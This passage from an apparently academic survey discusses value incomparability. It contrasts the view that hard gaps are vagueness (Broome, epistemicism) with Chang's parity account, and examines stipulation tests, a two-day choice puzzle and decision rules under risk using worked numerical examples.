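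The remaining objection is that the hard gap in the middle may be unnecessary. Elson considers the view that both phenomena occur but nobody can tell them apart. He thinks that no evidence could support this view and that the only objection to it is that it is less economical. That is too quick for a model like this one, which differs from Broome's on the definite question of whether it is false, or only not definitely true, that leaving is better than staying when k is 0. But the model itself provides no way to answer this question.

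### A boundary nobody can know

Supervaluation treats all the admissible weights alike, so there is no further fact about which is correct. Epistemicists believe there is such a fact. On their view, "tall" and "better" each have an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance and every borderline sentence is either true or false. The collapsing principle then has nothing to apply to, since it concerns sentences that are neither.

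Epistemicism leads to much the same conclusion about Sartre's pupil as Regan's view that people mistake uncertainty about a ranking for the lack of one. An epistemicist can add that this uncertainty is no more surprising than uncertainty about the exact height at which men become tall.

However, epistemicism alone does not show that the options are ranked, because "better" could have an exact, unknowable boundary with a hard gap beside it. Ruling this out requires a link between being good and being better. According to Dorr and colleagues, Flanigan and Halstead used such a link in 2018 to argue that options must be comparable if epistemicism is true. Dorr and colleagues develop a more general version, which they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better than the second.

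Their argument uses a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 a year more than the one before. If the reasoning behind the small-improvement argument is sound, then for any two neighbours in the series there should be some legal career that forms a hard gap with both. Now suppose that some careers in the series are good and others are not. At some point a career that is not good has a good one as its neighbour. Take the legal career that supposedly forms a hard gap with both:

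- If the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not good.
- If the legal career is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it.

Either way, the legal career does not form a hard gap with both. The argument requires only that each career is either good or not, and nobody has to know where the boundary lies.

A defender of hard gaps could reply that they occur everywhere except across the boundary of "good". But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and speakers can draw those lines in different places. Each line would remove more gaps, until few or none were left. It would also be strange if the considerations that make careers hard to compare no longer did so whenever two careers fell on opposite sides of such a line.

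*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. The numerical example shows one way to resist the principle. Suppose that an option is good exactly when it scores at least 5 at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. An option with scores of (5, 5) is then good. Leaving, with scores of (7, 3), is not good, because it scores 4.6 when w is 0.4. But leaving scores 5.4 when w is 0.6, so the good option does not beat it at every weight. If "better" also requires a higher score at every weight, a good option can fail to be better than one that is not good. Dorr and colleagues would object that people don't use the words this way, since it sounds obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

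### What "not as good as" implies

Dorr and colleagues also argue for complete comparability directly from ordinary language. Their thesis is that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. This leaves out the number four and the colour blue, which cannot be assessed for tastiness.

The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" seems plainly valid. But if the papers formed a hard gap, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The same pattern seems valid for any comparative, even one made from an invented adjective. Negation alone does not explain this, since nobody would infer from "My carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

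Opponents could say that speakers who use "as good as" assume that the two things are comparable, just as speakers who say "Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage" assume that Ryan has a Ferrari. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the comparison into a conditional: "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−." The speaker does not seem to assume that the papers are comparable, even if one is better written and the other more accurate. By contrast, someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari.

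This evidence is about English comparatives, and a philosopher might answer that ordinary speakers generalise from easy cases. But the same sort of evidence supports the transitivity of "better", which the small-improvement argument depends on. Anyone who trusts ordinary inference about transitivity but not about comparability needs a reason for the difference. Philosophers who reject transitivity, or who deny that every vague sentence is either true or not, can avoid the argument more easily. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume complete comparability and derive further controversial conclusions from it, though they acknowledge that opponents may treat those conclusions as more reasons to reject it.

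Complete comparability does not require epistemicism, because supervaluationism also makes it definitely true that leaving is better than staying, worse than staying, or equally good. The two theories disagree about whether a particular one of these relations holds. A supervaluationist can accept everything that Dorr and colleagues infer from ordinary language and still deny that the pupil is ignorant of a ranking.

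Chang finds it hard to believe in a hidden ranking, in which there is always a precise truth that "we are too stupid to discover" about whether one more dollar of salary makes a career in banking better than one in interior design. Dorr and colleagues reply that ordinary vague words have equally surprising consequences. If we keep ordinary logic for vague words, then a career that becomes good as its pay rises must at some point go from not good to good with one extra cent.

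Their reply also shows that Broome cannot avoid the problem completely. Suppose that banking starts out definitely worse than design and becomes definitely better as its salary rises. On every sharpening, some dollar makes banking better, so it is definitely true that some dollar does. Broome can add that no dollar definitely does, since the dollar differs between sharpenings. An epistemicist has to say that one particular dollar does and that nobody will ever know which. Chang allows that baldness might have such an exact boundary, but thinks that values such as justice and well-being do not, because they involve differences in quality that an exact scale would miss.

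## Two tests: arbitrary stipulation and repeated choice

Vagueness and a hard gap can feel the same to the person choosing, so Chang and Broome try to distinguish them by what people can do about them. Chang considers what happens when someone settles a comparison by arbitrary stipulation, Broome considers what happens when someone faces the same gap on two successive days, and they reach opposite conclusions.

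### Settling a comparison by decree

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang uses a sorting game to introduce the stipulation test. Jack has to put people into one pile for "bald" and another for "not bald". He knows everything about Herbert's hair, Herbert is a borderline case, and nothing depends on the result, so Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill knows just as much and puts Herbert in the other pile, they have made different arbitrary decisions but do not really disagree. Now suppose they must sort a pair of acts, one that keeps a promise and one that brings about great happiness, by whether the first is morally better. Flipping a coin seems inappropriate here, and if Jack and Jill sort the pair differently, they do disagree.

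In a later chapter, published in Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume, Chang uses the term "resolutional remainder" for the question that the coin flip leaves open. Suppose you cannot rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design, and you stipulate that banking is better. You can act on that stipulation, but how the careers compare is as open a question as before. By contrast, if Herbert is borderline bald and you stipulate that he is bald, Chang thinks there is nothing more to ask. She concludes that gaps are not cases of vagueness.

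The test excludes outside reasons. A million-dollar reward would be a reason to call Herbert bald, but it has no bearing on his hair. In the numerical example, stipulation means fixing the weight w. If the pupil declares that w is 0.45, staying beats both ways of leaving. On Broome's view, he has then picked one admissible meaning of "better". Chang would say that he can still wonder whether his mother's care deserves that much weight.

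The test has no force against epistemicists, because on their view a decree about Herbert may be false and so doesn't settle his case either. Chang does apply the test to vagueness in the world, as opposed to language. Some philosophers hold that when it is indeterminate whether a droplet is part of a cloud, it is indeterminate which of several fully determinate worlds is actual. Chang thinks we could settle even this question by stipulating that one of those worlds is actual. That is hard to accept, because if the vagueness is in the cloud itself, it is unclear how a decree could resolve it.

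Chang also had an earlier argument, based on what people are inclined to say. Insofar as we are willing to call Herbert bald, we are equally willing to call him not bald. In a gap, by contrast, we incline towards "not better" without any matching inclination towards "better". Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, thinks this misdescribes gaps. Someone asked whether Quine or Wittgenstein is the better philosopher will lean towards Quine when thinking about rigour and towards Wittgenstein when thinking about insight. Chang admitted that the argument's force was not altogether clear, and the case for distinguishing gaps from vagueness now rests mainly on the stipulation test.

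### High stakes and finger paintings

Constantinescu answers the stipulation test by arguing that people treat a borderline case as arbitrary only when nothing depends on it. Suppose Jack and Jill's boss plans to kill everyone in the "bald" pile. Jack and Jill should no longer toss a coin over Herbert, and any disagreement between them matters, yet he is as much a borderline case as before. British tax law provides a real example, since it charges VAT on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes. In 1991 the customs authorities challenged the classification of Jaffa Cakes as cakes, and the two sides argued it in court. Nobody thought a coin should decide the case, even though "cake" remained as vague as before.

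Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, describes a case in which the indeterminacy comes from personal identity rather than conflicting values. A woman called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether she is the person who comes out, Omega. Before she goes in, a broker offers her luxuries and makes her choose who will do forced labour in return. It can be Omega or a bystander, Beta, but Omega would have to work twice as hard and twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she should choose Omega, because she should work for her own luxuries. If she is not, she should choose Beta, because Beta would suffer less. So it is indeterminate what she should do, and flipping a coin would seem callous.

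Williams also explains why the question stays open after Alpha has chosen. By choosing Omega, she commits to the judgment that she is Omega. If someone else in her position made the opposite choice, she would have to say that this person had judged wrongly. But both guesses would be groundless, so she must admit that her own way of deciding is unreliable. She is therefore repeatedly tempted to reopen the question, and when the stakes are high, the result is what Williams calls angst.

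Chang answers that the remainder depends on neither stakes nor anxiety. Suppose a primary-school teacher compares two very different finger paintings, one by Timmy and one by Tommy, and cannot say which is more beautiful. Little is at stake, but stipulating that Timmy's is more beautiful would not settle how the paintings compare. The question would remain open even if she were a confident person who never thought about it again.

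This answers Constantinescu better than it answers Williams. On Williams's account, a groundless guess is unreliable whatever the stakes, and high stakes only make people notice it. The teacher's guess and Jack's guess about Herbert are then both unreliable. The painting example is also less persuasive than the career example, because if the teacher says "Timmy's, then", many people would think there was nothing left to find out.

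The test needs a comparison that is vague, trivial and unrelated to value. Constantinescu (2016) supplies one in *Vague Comparisons*. In photographs from the late 1920s, Gandhi has short, thinning hair spread fairly evenly over his scalp, while Churchill has longer, thicker hair with bare patches. Suppose we settle which of them is balder by stipulating that it is Gandhi. Someone could still ask whether Churchill's bare patches should count for more, much as the pupil could ask about his mother. If that question is a remainder, then remainders come from comparing things along several dimensions, and vague comparisons have them too. Chang could say that the two men are on a par in baldness, as she suggests a bicycle and a length of timber might be in bulkiness, but then she could no longer use comparisons like this one to show how vagueness behaves. Her own example of vagueness, Herbert, differs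 from the careers example in two ways. It concerns "bald" rather than "balder", and it doesn't involve weighing one good against another.

Another possible reply, which Chang attributes to Constantinescu, is that stipulation fails in gaps because they concern value. Chang says that anyone who holds this must explain why value should matter. One candidate explanation is W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts are by nature always open to further dispute. Chang also says that if making "better" precise never answers the question, vagueness no longer explains anything. That claim is too strong, because even if what remains unresolved has some other source, vagueness could still explain why leaving by the safer route is not definitely better than staying.

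Ryan Wasserman objected that Chang begs the question. By her report, he complained that a remainder presupposes an unknown ordinary ranking, although she had argued separately that ignorance does not explain these cases. Chang replies that calling the question open does not imply that one of the three ordinary relations is the answer, since the answer might be parity. The reply is fair, but it shows that the test establishes little. Stipulating that banking is better leaves a question open whenever there is some other fact about how the careers compare. That fact could be parity, a hidden ranking, or that no comparison holds. Even if Chang is right about remainders, she has at most ruled out one kind of vagueness.

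Constantinescu suggests in a footnote that the coin flip counts against parity too. If two acts are on a par and either choice is permissible, Jack and Jill should be free to flip a coin. Chang can distinguish choosing an act by a coin flip from declaring it better by a coin flip. When two acts are exactly equal, we may choose between them by tossing a coin, but the toss cannot make one of them better.

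### Whether stipulation settles baldness

Magnell (2024) argues in *Vague Disagreements* that defenders of vagueness need not claim that stipulation can always resolve it, and that they can accept remainders and substantive disagreement.

In *Against metaphysics by fiat*, Zeller (2025) goes further and argues that stipulation does not settle whether Herbert is bald. On Zeller's view, a judgment resolves such a question only if the facts about Herbert's hair and the meaning of "bald" provide conclusive reasons for it. But Herbert resembles bald men in some ways and men with full heads of hair in others, and each resemblance is a reason to classify him one way. A stipulation removes neither resemblance. Suppose that Herbert and Harry are both exactly halfway between the clear cases. If you stipulate that Herbert is bald but say nothing about Harry, Herbert is still just like Harry.

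Zeller contrasts this with a ball game whose rules do not cover a ball that lands exactly on the goal line. There is no reason to call it either a goal or a miss, so a free decision might settle the matter. Zeller suspects that Chang has confused vague words with incomplete rules of this kind.

Experiments on colour words give this some support. When people go through a series of patches from clear orange to clear yellow, they start saying "yellow" at some point. When they go the other way, they stop saying it before they get back to that point. So they may call the same patch yellow when moving towards yellow and not yellow when moving towards orange. Zeller suggests that the patch resembles both colours and the order makes one resemblance more noticeable. The experiments show how people classify borderline cases, not how they should, though Zeller thinks Chang would need a reason to call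 all these speakers irrational.

Chang could reply that Zeller asks too much of a resolution, and that it may be enough for the decree to give "bald" a sharper meaning that we know applies to Herbert. On that standard, however, the pupil also settles his question by setting w at 0.45, because "better" then has a sharper meaning that we know applies to staying. Chang needs a standard that the decree about Herbert meets and the decree about the careers fails. The obvious candidate is that there is more to how two careers compare than the meaning of "better" supplies, whereas there is no more to baldness than the meaning of "bald" supplies. Many readers will find this plausible, but it is close to what Chang and Broome disagree about, so the test cannot persuade someone who does not already share the intuition.

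### Broome's two-day puzzle

*Incommensurateness is vagueness* (Broome 2021) adds a third argument to its two formal ones, based on a puzzle about choice. On the first day, Sartre's pupil can stay with his mother (S) or leave by the safer route (L+), and he stays. Overnight the safer route closes. On the second day he can stay or leave by the more dangerous route (L), and he leaves. Neither choice seems wrong, because each time he did not choose the worse of his two options. But he ends up with L when he could have had L+, which is definitely better. If he had faced all three options at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen L.

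Broome assumes that every relevant good, including duty to a parent and national honour, already counts towards which option is better. He also assumes that when there are only two options, the pupil ought to choose one if and only if it is better. So the pupil may choose either option unless the other is better.

In the numerical example, L+ ties with S when w is 0.475, L ties with S when w is 0.5, and higher weights favour leaving. Staying on the first day is therefore permissible only if w is at most 0.475, and leaving on the second day is permissible only if w is at least 0.5.

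| Weight on the cause | Day one: S over L+ | Day two: L over S |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.475 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Between 0.475 and 0.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | Wrong | Permissible |

No weight makes both choices permissible, and weights between 0.475 and 0.5 make both wrong. So if the gap is vagueness and each weight is a sharpening, the pupil definitely made at least one wrong choice, although neither choice is definitely wrong. In the same way, supervaluation makes "he is tall or he is not" definitely true of a borderline tall man, although neither half is definitely true.

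Broome thinks this verdict is right, and that it comes from a difference in degree between the two vague comparisons. L+ is closer than L to being definitely better than staying, so the pupil's case for staying was weaker on the first day, when he stayed, than on the second, when he left. A hard gap has no such difference, because staying and leaving are both definitely permissible on both days.

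### Three explanations that assume a hard gap

Someone who believes in hard gaps could try to find the pupil's mistake elsewhere. Broome considers three such attempts and thinks none succeeds.

Broome once proposed the first himself. When the pupil decides to stay, he forms an intention, and intentions tend to last. If he still intends to stay on the second day, he will turn down the dangerous route. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. But the pupil may well reconsider and change his mind, which this account does not rule out.

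Chang's idea of commitment suggests another explanation, though Broome says that Chang has not explicitly offered it as a solution. If the pupil commits himself to his mother on the first day, staying may become better than L+ and therefore better than L, so leaving on the second day would be a mistake. Broome replies that self-made values can be hard to weigh against other values. Only total devotion to one value would rule that out, so we can suppose that the pupil has made all his commitments and still faces a gap. The pupil may also drift into staying without committing himself to anything, and Chang agrees that deciding to do something is not the same as committing to it.

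Rabinowicz's explanation relies on his account of permissible preferences. The pupil may prefer either option in each gap, but he may not prefer S to L+, L+ to L, and L to S all at once, because those preferences form a circle. If his choices express his preferences, he has made a mistake.

Broome asks why circular preferences are impermissible. Rabinowicz cannot answer that "better" is never circular, since he defines "better" in terms of permissible preferences. He can point out that people with circular preferences will make a series of swaps that leaves them worse off than when they started. But the pupil's loss is an example of this, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to explain. Rabinowicz also suggests that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more strongly, which would rule out circular preferences because "more strongly" cannot be circular. But then the pupil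 never had circular preferences. Unless he chose against his preferences by accident, he must have changed them overnight, which again raises the question of what is wrong with changing one's mind.

Suppose each weight represents a permissible set of priorities. The pupil might give the cause a weight of 0.45 on the first day and 0.55 on the second, and each choice would be right by his priorities at the time. Broome's verdict holds only because he treats the weights as ways of making one word precise. All of them apply on both days, so the pupil cannot escape criticism by switching between them.

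### Does the first choice bind the second?

Even if the pupil must have gone wrong somewhere, it does not follow that he should stay on the second day. Elson argues in an unpublished paper that it does. By Broome's account, Elson starts from the premise that the pupil ought not to choose S over L+ and then choose L over S. Once the pupil has chosen S over L+ on the first day, he can meet this requirement only by refusing L. Elson concludes that he ought to refuse it.

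Broome replies that the requirement may lapse once the pupil has made the first choice, and gives a case in which it must. Suppose both routes are definitely better than staying, for example because L scores (8, 4) and L+ scores (8.2, 4.2). The pupil wrongly stays on the first day. If the requirement still applied on the second day, he would have to stay again, when he should obviously leave and limit the damage.

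The reply shows that Elson's reasoning is not valid in general. But in Broome's case the first choice was definitely wrong and the second definitely right, which is not true in a gap. Elson could restrict the requirement to gaps, though he would need a reason to. Broome thinks the pupil is better described as someone who may come to regret staying on the first day and take the dangerous route to reverse that choice, even at a loss. If L+ was near the top of the range of gaps, staying was close to being definitely wrong, so most of the fault lies with the first choice. Broome sees nothing wrong with thinking this way.

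Williams also defends the vagueness reading but takes a position closer to Elson's. For Williams, each choice commits the pupil to some of the admissible weights, and he becomes incoherent if a later choice needs a weight he has ruled out. By staying on the first day, he rules out every weight above 0.475, so he cannot coherently leave on the second. The vagueness reading therefore does not settle what the pupil should do on the second day unless we add a view about how far past choices bind us.

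### Chang's defence of changing direction

Chang tells the same story about careers. You choose interior design over banking. Then someone offers you the same banking job without its year-end bonus, and you choose it over design. You end up with a worse job than the banking job you first turned down, which is a case of normative leakage. Chang agrees with Broome that this would be a mistake if the case were one of vagueness. She thinks you have done nothing irrational, so she counts that implication against the vagueness reading.

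To explain why, Chang imagines a place called Easy World, where everyone can see at once which of two options is better, or that they are equally good. There would always be a best career, a best place to live and a best person to marry, with the occasional tie. Rational people would only have to read off the answers and follow them. Even if the answers were hard to work out, people would still be discovering what to do rather than deciding it for themselves. Hard choices let people settle the direction of their own lives, and Chang thinks this has to include the freedom to change direction even if they lose something by it. She calls this "the freedom to leak normativity" and says it "is what hard cases are for".

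On this view, you can give yourself a new reason to take the banking job, even without the bonus, by committing yourself to the money you would earn. Commitment can also prevent a loss. If you had committed yourself to the independence of a design career, design might now be better than either banking job, and you would have reason to turn the second offer down. Chang's emphasis has changed. In a 2005 article that Williams quotes, Chang describes a similar loss and concludes that a person's other choices must limit which of two options on a par they can rationally choose.

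Chang and Broome thus agree about what vagueness implies but disagree about whether the pupil made a mistake. Broome starts from the thought that something ought to protect the pupil from ending up with L. Chang starts from the view that rational people may change course and accept the loss. Neither starting point is neutral enough to decide between the readings, and neither is Broome's minimal assumption about what we ought to do. On the parity reading, that assumption implies that both choices are permissible, which Chang accepts and Broome regards as a failure to explain what went wrong.

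Intuitions about the puzzle may also depend on what the pupil expects. In Chang's story the second offer comes as a surprise. Suppose instead that the pupil knows on the first day that the safer route will close, and plans to stay one night and then leave by the dangerous one. He is in effect choosing L when L+ is available, and neither Chang nor Broome should defend that choice. Chang's verdict is most plausible when the pupil makes each choice without knowing about the next and has really changed his mind.

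It is less plausible when the losses add up. Chang says that too much leakage would undermine rational agency, but the only limit she spells out is that the options in each choice must really be on a par, which does not limit the total loss. Suppose that after the second day the pupil can go back to staying, in a version that scores 0.2 less on both goods, and can then leave again in a version that also scores 0.2 less. Each new pair is still a gap, because the two options have worsened together. After six rounds of staying and leaving, he holds a version of leaving that scores (6, 2), which is worse than both L+ and S at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. He has gone from two options on a par to something definitely worse than both, without ever choosing the worse option in a pair.

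## Choices between uncertain outcomes

The pupil's losses over two days came from a series of choices, but a gap can also cause trouble in a single choice if the outcome depends on chance. In *Take the Sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items, and still has none when either is slightly improved. For Sartre's pupil, let S+ be a slightly better version of staying (S) that scores (3.2, 7.2). S+ forms a gap with both L and L+.

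Suppose two sealed boxes each contain the arrangements for one option, and the pupil must take a box and carry out the option inside. A fair coin toss decided which option went in which box, but he doesn't know how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | L+ | S+ |
| Second box | S | L |

At any weight w, the first box has an expected value of 5.2, the average of 3.2 + 4w and 7.2 − 4w. The second has an expected value of 5.0, so the first looks better. But on heads the choice is between L+ and S, and on tails between S+ and L. Both pairs are gaps, so the pupil knows in advance that the first box's contents are not determinately better than the second's.

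### Prospects or deference

Under one rule of choice, the pupil compares the boxes' prospects, meaning their possible outcomes and how probable each is, on every admissible ranking. In Hare's version, Prospectism, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on some utility function that fits the chooser's preferences. The second box doesn't have the highest expected utility on any such function, so the pupil must take the first.

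The other rule, Deferentialism, lets him defer to the preferences he would have if he knew how the coin had landed. Whichever way it landed, he would then have no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so he may take either.

Hare cautiously sides with Prospectism. Anything that counts in favour of the second box counts equally in favour of the first, which also has the small improvement. Hare also considers an altered second box that holds L on heads and S on tails. The first box would then be better however the coin fell, and taking the second would plainly be wrong. The altered box offers L and S with the same probabilities as the original, so if only prospects matter, taking the original second box is wrong too.

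Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the opposite verdict by defending the constraint that you are not required to choose either option if you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other. Schoenfield objects that theories that violate this constraint are "imposing requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value". What the pupil gets from the first box will be no better than what he would have found in the second, so it is hard to see what he gains by following the rule.

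### Where vagueness makes a difference

Whether Schoenfield's constraint applies depends on what a gap is. The table shows how much better the first box's contents are than the second's at three weights.

| w | On heads (L+ minus S) | On tails (S+ minus L) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

At every weight, the first box has the better contents on heads, on tails or on both. If each weight is a sharpening of "better", it is definitely true that the first box has the better contents in at least one case, although it is indeterminate which. The pupil also cannot be certain that neither box will bring about more value, because one of them does at almost every weight. Schoenfield's constraint therefore does not apply, and the first box is the better choice on every sharpening. Elson (2022) adds in *Incommensurability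 and Agency* that even permissive rules for acting under indeterminacy forbid an option that is not best on any sharpening.

At every weight, the first box's better outcome is 0.2 better than the second's better outcome, and its worse outcome is 0.2 better than the second's worse outcome, so this result does not require the pupil to be neutral about risk.

On the other two readings, L+ is definitely not better than S, and S+ is definitely not better than L. Schoenfield's constraint then applies, and anyone who thinks the pupil should take the first box needs a further principle.

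### Swapping the outcomes

In *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, Rabinowicz (2022) gives a principle called Switch, on which swapping an action's outcomes between two equally likely states does not change its value. A third box, with L on heads and S on tails, swaps the second box's outcomes, so by Switch the two are equally good. The first box is better than the third however the coin lands, so it is also better than the second.

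One objection is that the pupil's regret may differ between the second and third boxes. If he takes the third, he will learn that the first held a better version of the same option, whereas if he takes the second, he will learn only that the first held something in a gap with what he got. Rabinowicz answers by adding a fourth box with S+ on heads and L+ on tails, which is better than the second however the coin falls. The second and third boxes then give the same cause for regret.

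Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend this kind of swap without comparing leaving and staying directly. Their argument uses a third outcome that is worse than both in every respect, which for the pupil might be prison. Suppose that three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Leave | Stay | Prison |
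| Gamble 2 | Prison | Stay | Leave |
| Gamble 3 | Stay | Prison | Leave |
| Gamble 4 | Stay | Leave | Prison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that prison has swapped states with leaving or with staying. Prison is easy to compare with either, so it should not matter which of two equally likely states brings which outcome. By transitivity, the pupil should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both lead to prison in state 3, so he can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only in that leaving and staying have swapped between states 1 and 2, and he should be indifferent to that swap as well.

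Someone who defers can reject the assumption about easy comparisons, since it is close to what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson reply that rejecting it would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. Otherwise, the person who defers must give up either transitivity or the principle that one can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Giving up either is harder to accept than the conclusion that the pupil should take the first box.

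Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, who side with deference, object that Hare's argument depends on a fair coin. If the coin were biased, the third box would still be worse than the first, but it would no longer have the same prospects as the second. Rabinowicz accepts this limit and thinks the first box might well remain better if the bias were slight. In the pupil's case, the first box remains better at every weight as long as the probability of heads is between 0.375 and 0.625. But under Hare's own rule, even the slightest bias makes the second box permissible, because the rule admits every utility function that fits the chooser's preferences, however large the differences the function assigns.

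### Parity and incomparability come apart

Rabinowicz also uses his account of permissible preferences to argue for the first box. Suppose that a permissible ordering ranks L+ first, then L, S+ and S. On heads, the first box gives the better outcome, and the gap runs from the top of the ordering, L+, to the bottom, S. On tails, the second box gives the better outcome, but the gap runs only from L to S+, which lies inside that range. The first box's advantage is therefore larger, whatever numbers we assign to the ranks. The same holds if the ordering is S+, S, L+, L. In any other complete ordering, the second box never gives the better outcome.

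A permissible ordering may itself contain gaps. If the pupil may fill them by coming to prefer one option, Rabinowicz thinks the incomplete ordering should contain whatever its permissible completions have in common, including the preference for the first box. This applies to options on a par, but not to options that are incomparable in his strict sense, where neither a preference nor indifference is permissible. His example is the painful death of one's mother and that of one's father. In such cases, it seems compelling that two gambles are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state. Switch seems just as compelling, but the two principles conflict. Rabinowicz calls this a paradox he does not know how to resolve.

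Raz may avoid this paradox, because the options he calls incomparable may count as on a par by Rabinowicz's definition. The paradox remains for anyone who thinks that incomparability makes every preference between the options a mistake.

### How much authority an informed self has

Deference is much less attractive when applied to people instead of states. Steele (2022), in *Incommensurability That Can(not) Be Ignored*, imagines choosing between two transparent boxes of gifts for the twins Pablo and Penelope. One box gives Pablo an opera ticket and Penelope a ticket to a sports match. The other swaps the tickets and adds a dollar for each twin. The twins benefit equally from the same gifts, and there is a gap between the two tickets even when a dollar is added to one of them. Neither box is better for either twin, yet the box with the dollars is surely better overall.

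Steele does not conclude that deference also fails for states. A fully informed version of you has some authority over what you should prefer, whereas a version of you that cared about only one twin would have none. Deference depends on that authority, which Francis and Gustafsson question with a pair of bets. One pays a prize if a coin lands heads, and the other pays the same prize if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know that your informed self will not be. So you should not adopt every attitude you know your informed self will have, and a defender of deference has to explain why you should still adopt its lack of preference.

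Francis and Gustafsson also deny that concern for outcomes supports deference. In the pupil's case, the first box gives both the national cause and his mother's care an equal chance of 7.2 or 3.2, while the second gives each an equal chance of 7 or 3. The first box therefore offers better prospects for each good, and the pupil can see this without weighing the two goods against each other. A believer in incomparability can use this argument too. Schoenfield could still reply that the pupil will receive one outcome, not a set of prospects, and that whichever outcome he receives will be no better overall than the one he gave up.

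Doody takes this point further in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) and *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2022) with a case that is more awkward for Prospectism. In a version with the pupil's numbers, he can have the first box for a fee that lowers both scores of its contents by 0.025, or he can roll a die for free. If the die shows 1, he gets the second box. Otherwise he gets the first box without the fee. Paying is worth 5.175 at every weight and rolling is worth about 5.167, so Prospectism requires him to pay. Yet rolling has a five-in-six chance of giving him the same thing without the fee. If it doesn't, he gets something that forms a gap with what he would have paid for. Rolling seems never to turn out worse and will probably turn out better, so it is strange to call it irrational.

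Doody shows that one cannot permit rolling in such cases while keeping transitivity, ordinary dominance and a modest principle about balanced gains. That principle requires indifference when the possible gains on each side balance, and it applies only when the outcomes in each state can be compared. Doody thinks the most promising responses are to forbid rolling or to give up transitivity.

The vagueness reading removes much of the puzzle. At every weight, when the die shows 1, the contents of the second box are worse on heads, on tails or on both, even after the fee. So it is definitely false that rolling never turns out worse. A believer in parity must accept that rolling never turns out worse and usually turns out better, and then either forbid rolling anyway or give up one of Doody's other principles.

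### From risk to an argument against gaps

Other philosophers have used risk to question whether gaps exist at all. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, introduces the principle of Negative Dominance: one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This principle allows a preference for the first of Hare's boxes, because L+ is better than L. But suppose a shopper has no preference between keeping her fruit and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. A fifty-fifty gamble between the two trades would give her, on average, one more apple and one more orange, which she would like. Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer the gamble to keeping her fruit, because she prefers neither trade to keeping it.

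Lederman proves that, if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with a standard axiom, Independence. This axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is preferred. Lederman keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance, drops Independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.

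Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to a gamble between two jobs, with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays linearly should prefer the certain job. That person may still have no preference between the certain job and either job in the gamble.

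Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn the conflict into an argument against gaps. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life form a gap, and that a coin will decide the lives of two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles reversed |
| Lottery 2 | Two artists with slightly better lives | Two bankers |

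In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of either career, but the artist's life is better in lottery 2. So lottery 2 gives each person better prospects and seems better overall. Yet each of its outcomes forms a gap with each outcome of lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance lottery 2 is not better. One way to avoid this conflict is to deny that the two lives form a gap.

Tarsney and colleagues accept that someone who believes in gaps can instead reject Negative Dominance, and they think this is most natural on the vagueness reading. They suggest the weaker principle that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition. If a completion ranks the improved artist's life above the banker's, two improved artists are better than one ordinary artist and one banker.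 If it does not, the banker's life is better than the ordinary artist's, so two bankers are better than one of each.

Someone who believes in parity can also adopt the weaker principle if the completions stand for permissible preferences, but must then give up deference, because Schoenfield's constraint leads to Negative Dominance or something stronger. Egalitarians may reject the argument's other principle, that better prospects for everyone make a lottery better overall, because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be. Tarsney and colleagues also describe lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes in which this principle conflicts with Negative Dominance even though there are no gaps. At least one of the two principles therefore fails in some cases without gaps, which weakens the case for using them together to show that gaps do not exist.

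## What each reading permits when the gaps are filled

The arguments from risk do not show that gaps are an illusion, so people still have to choose between options with a gap between them. To do so, they can adopt a completion, which is a ranking that fills every gap and keeps every original comparison. A partial order is a transitive ranking that may contain gaps but has no ties, and Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has a completion.

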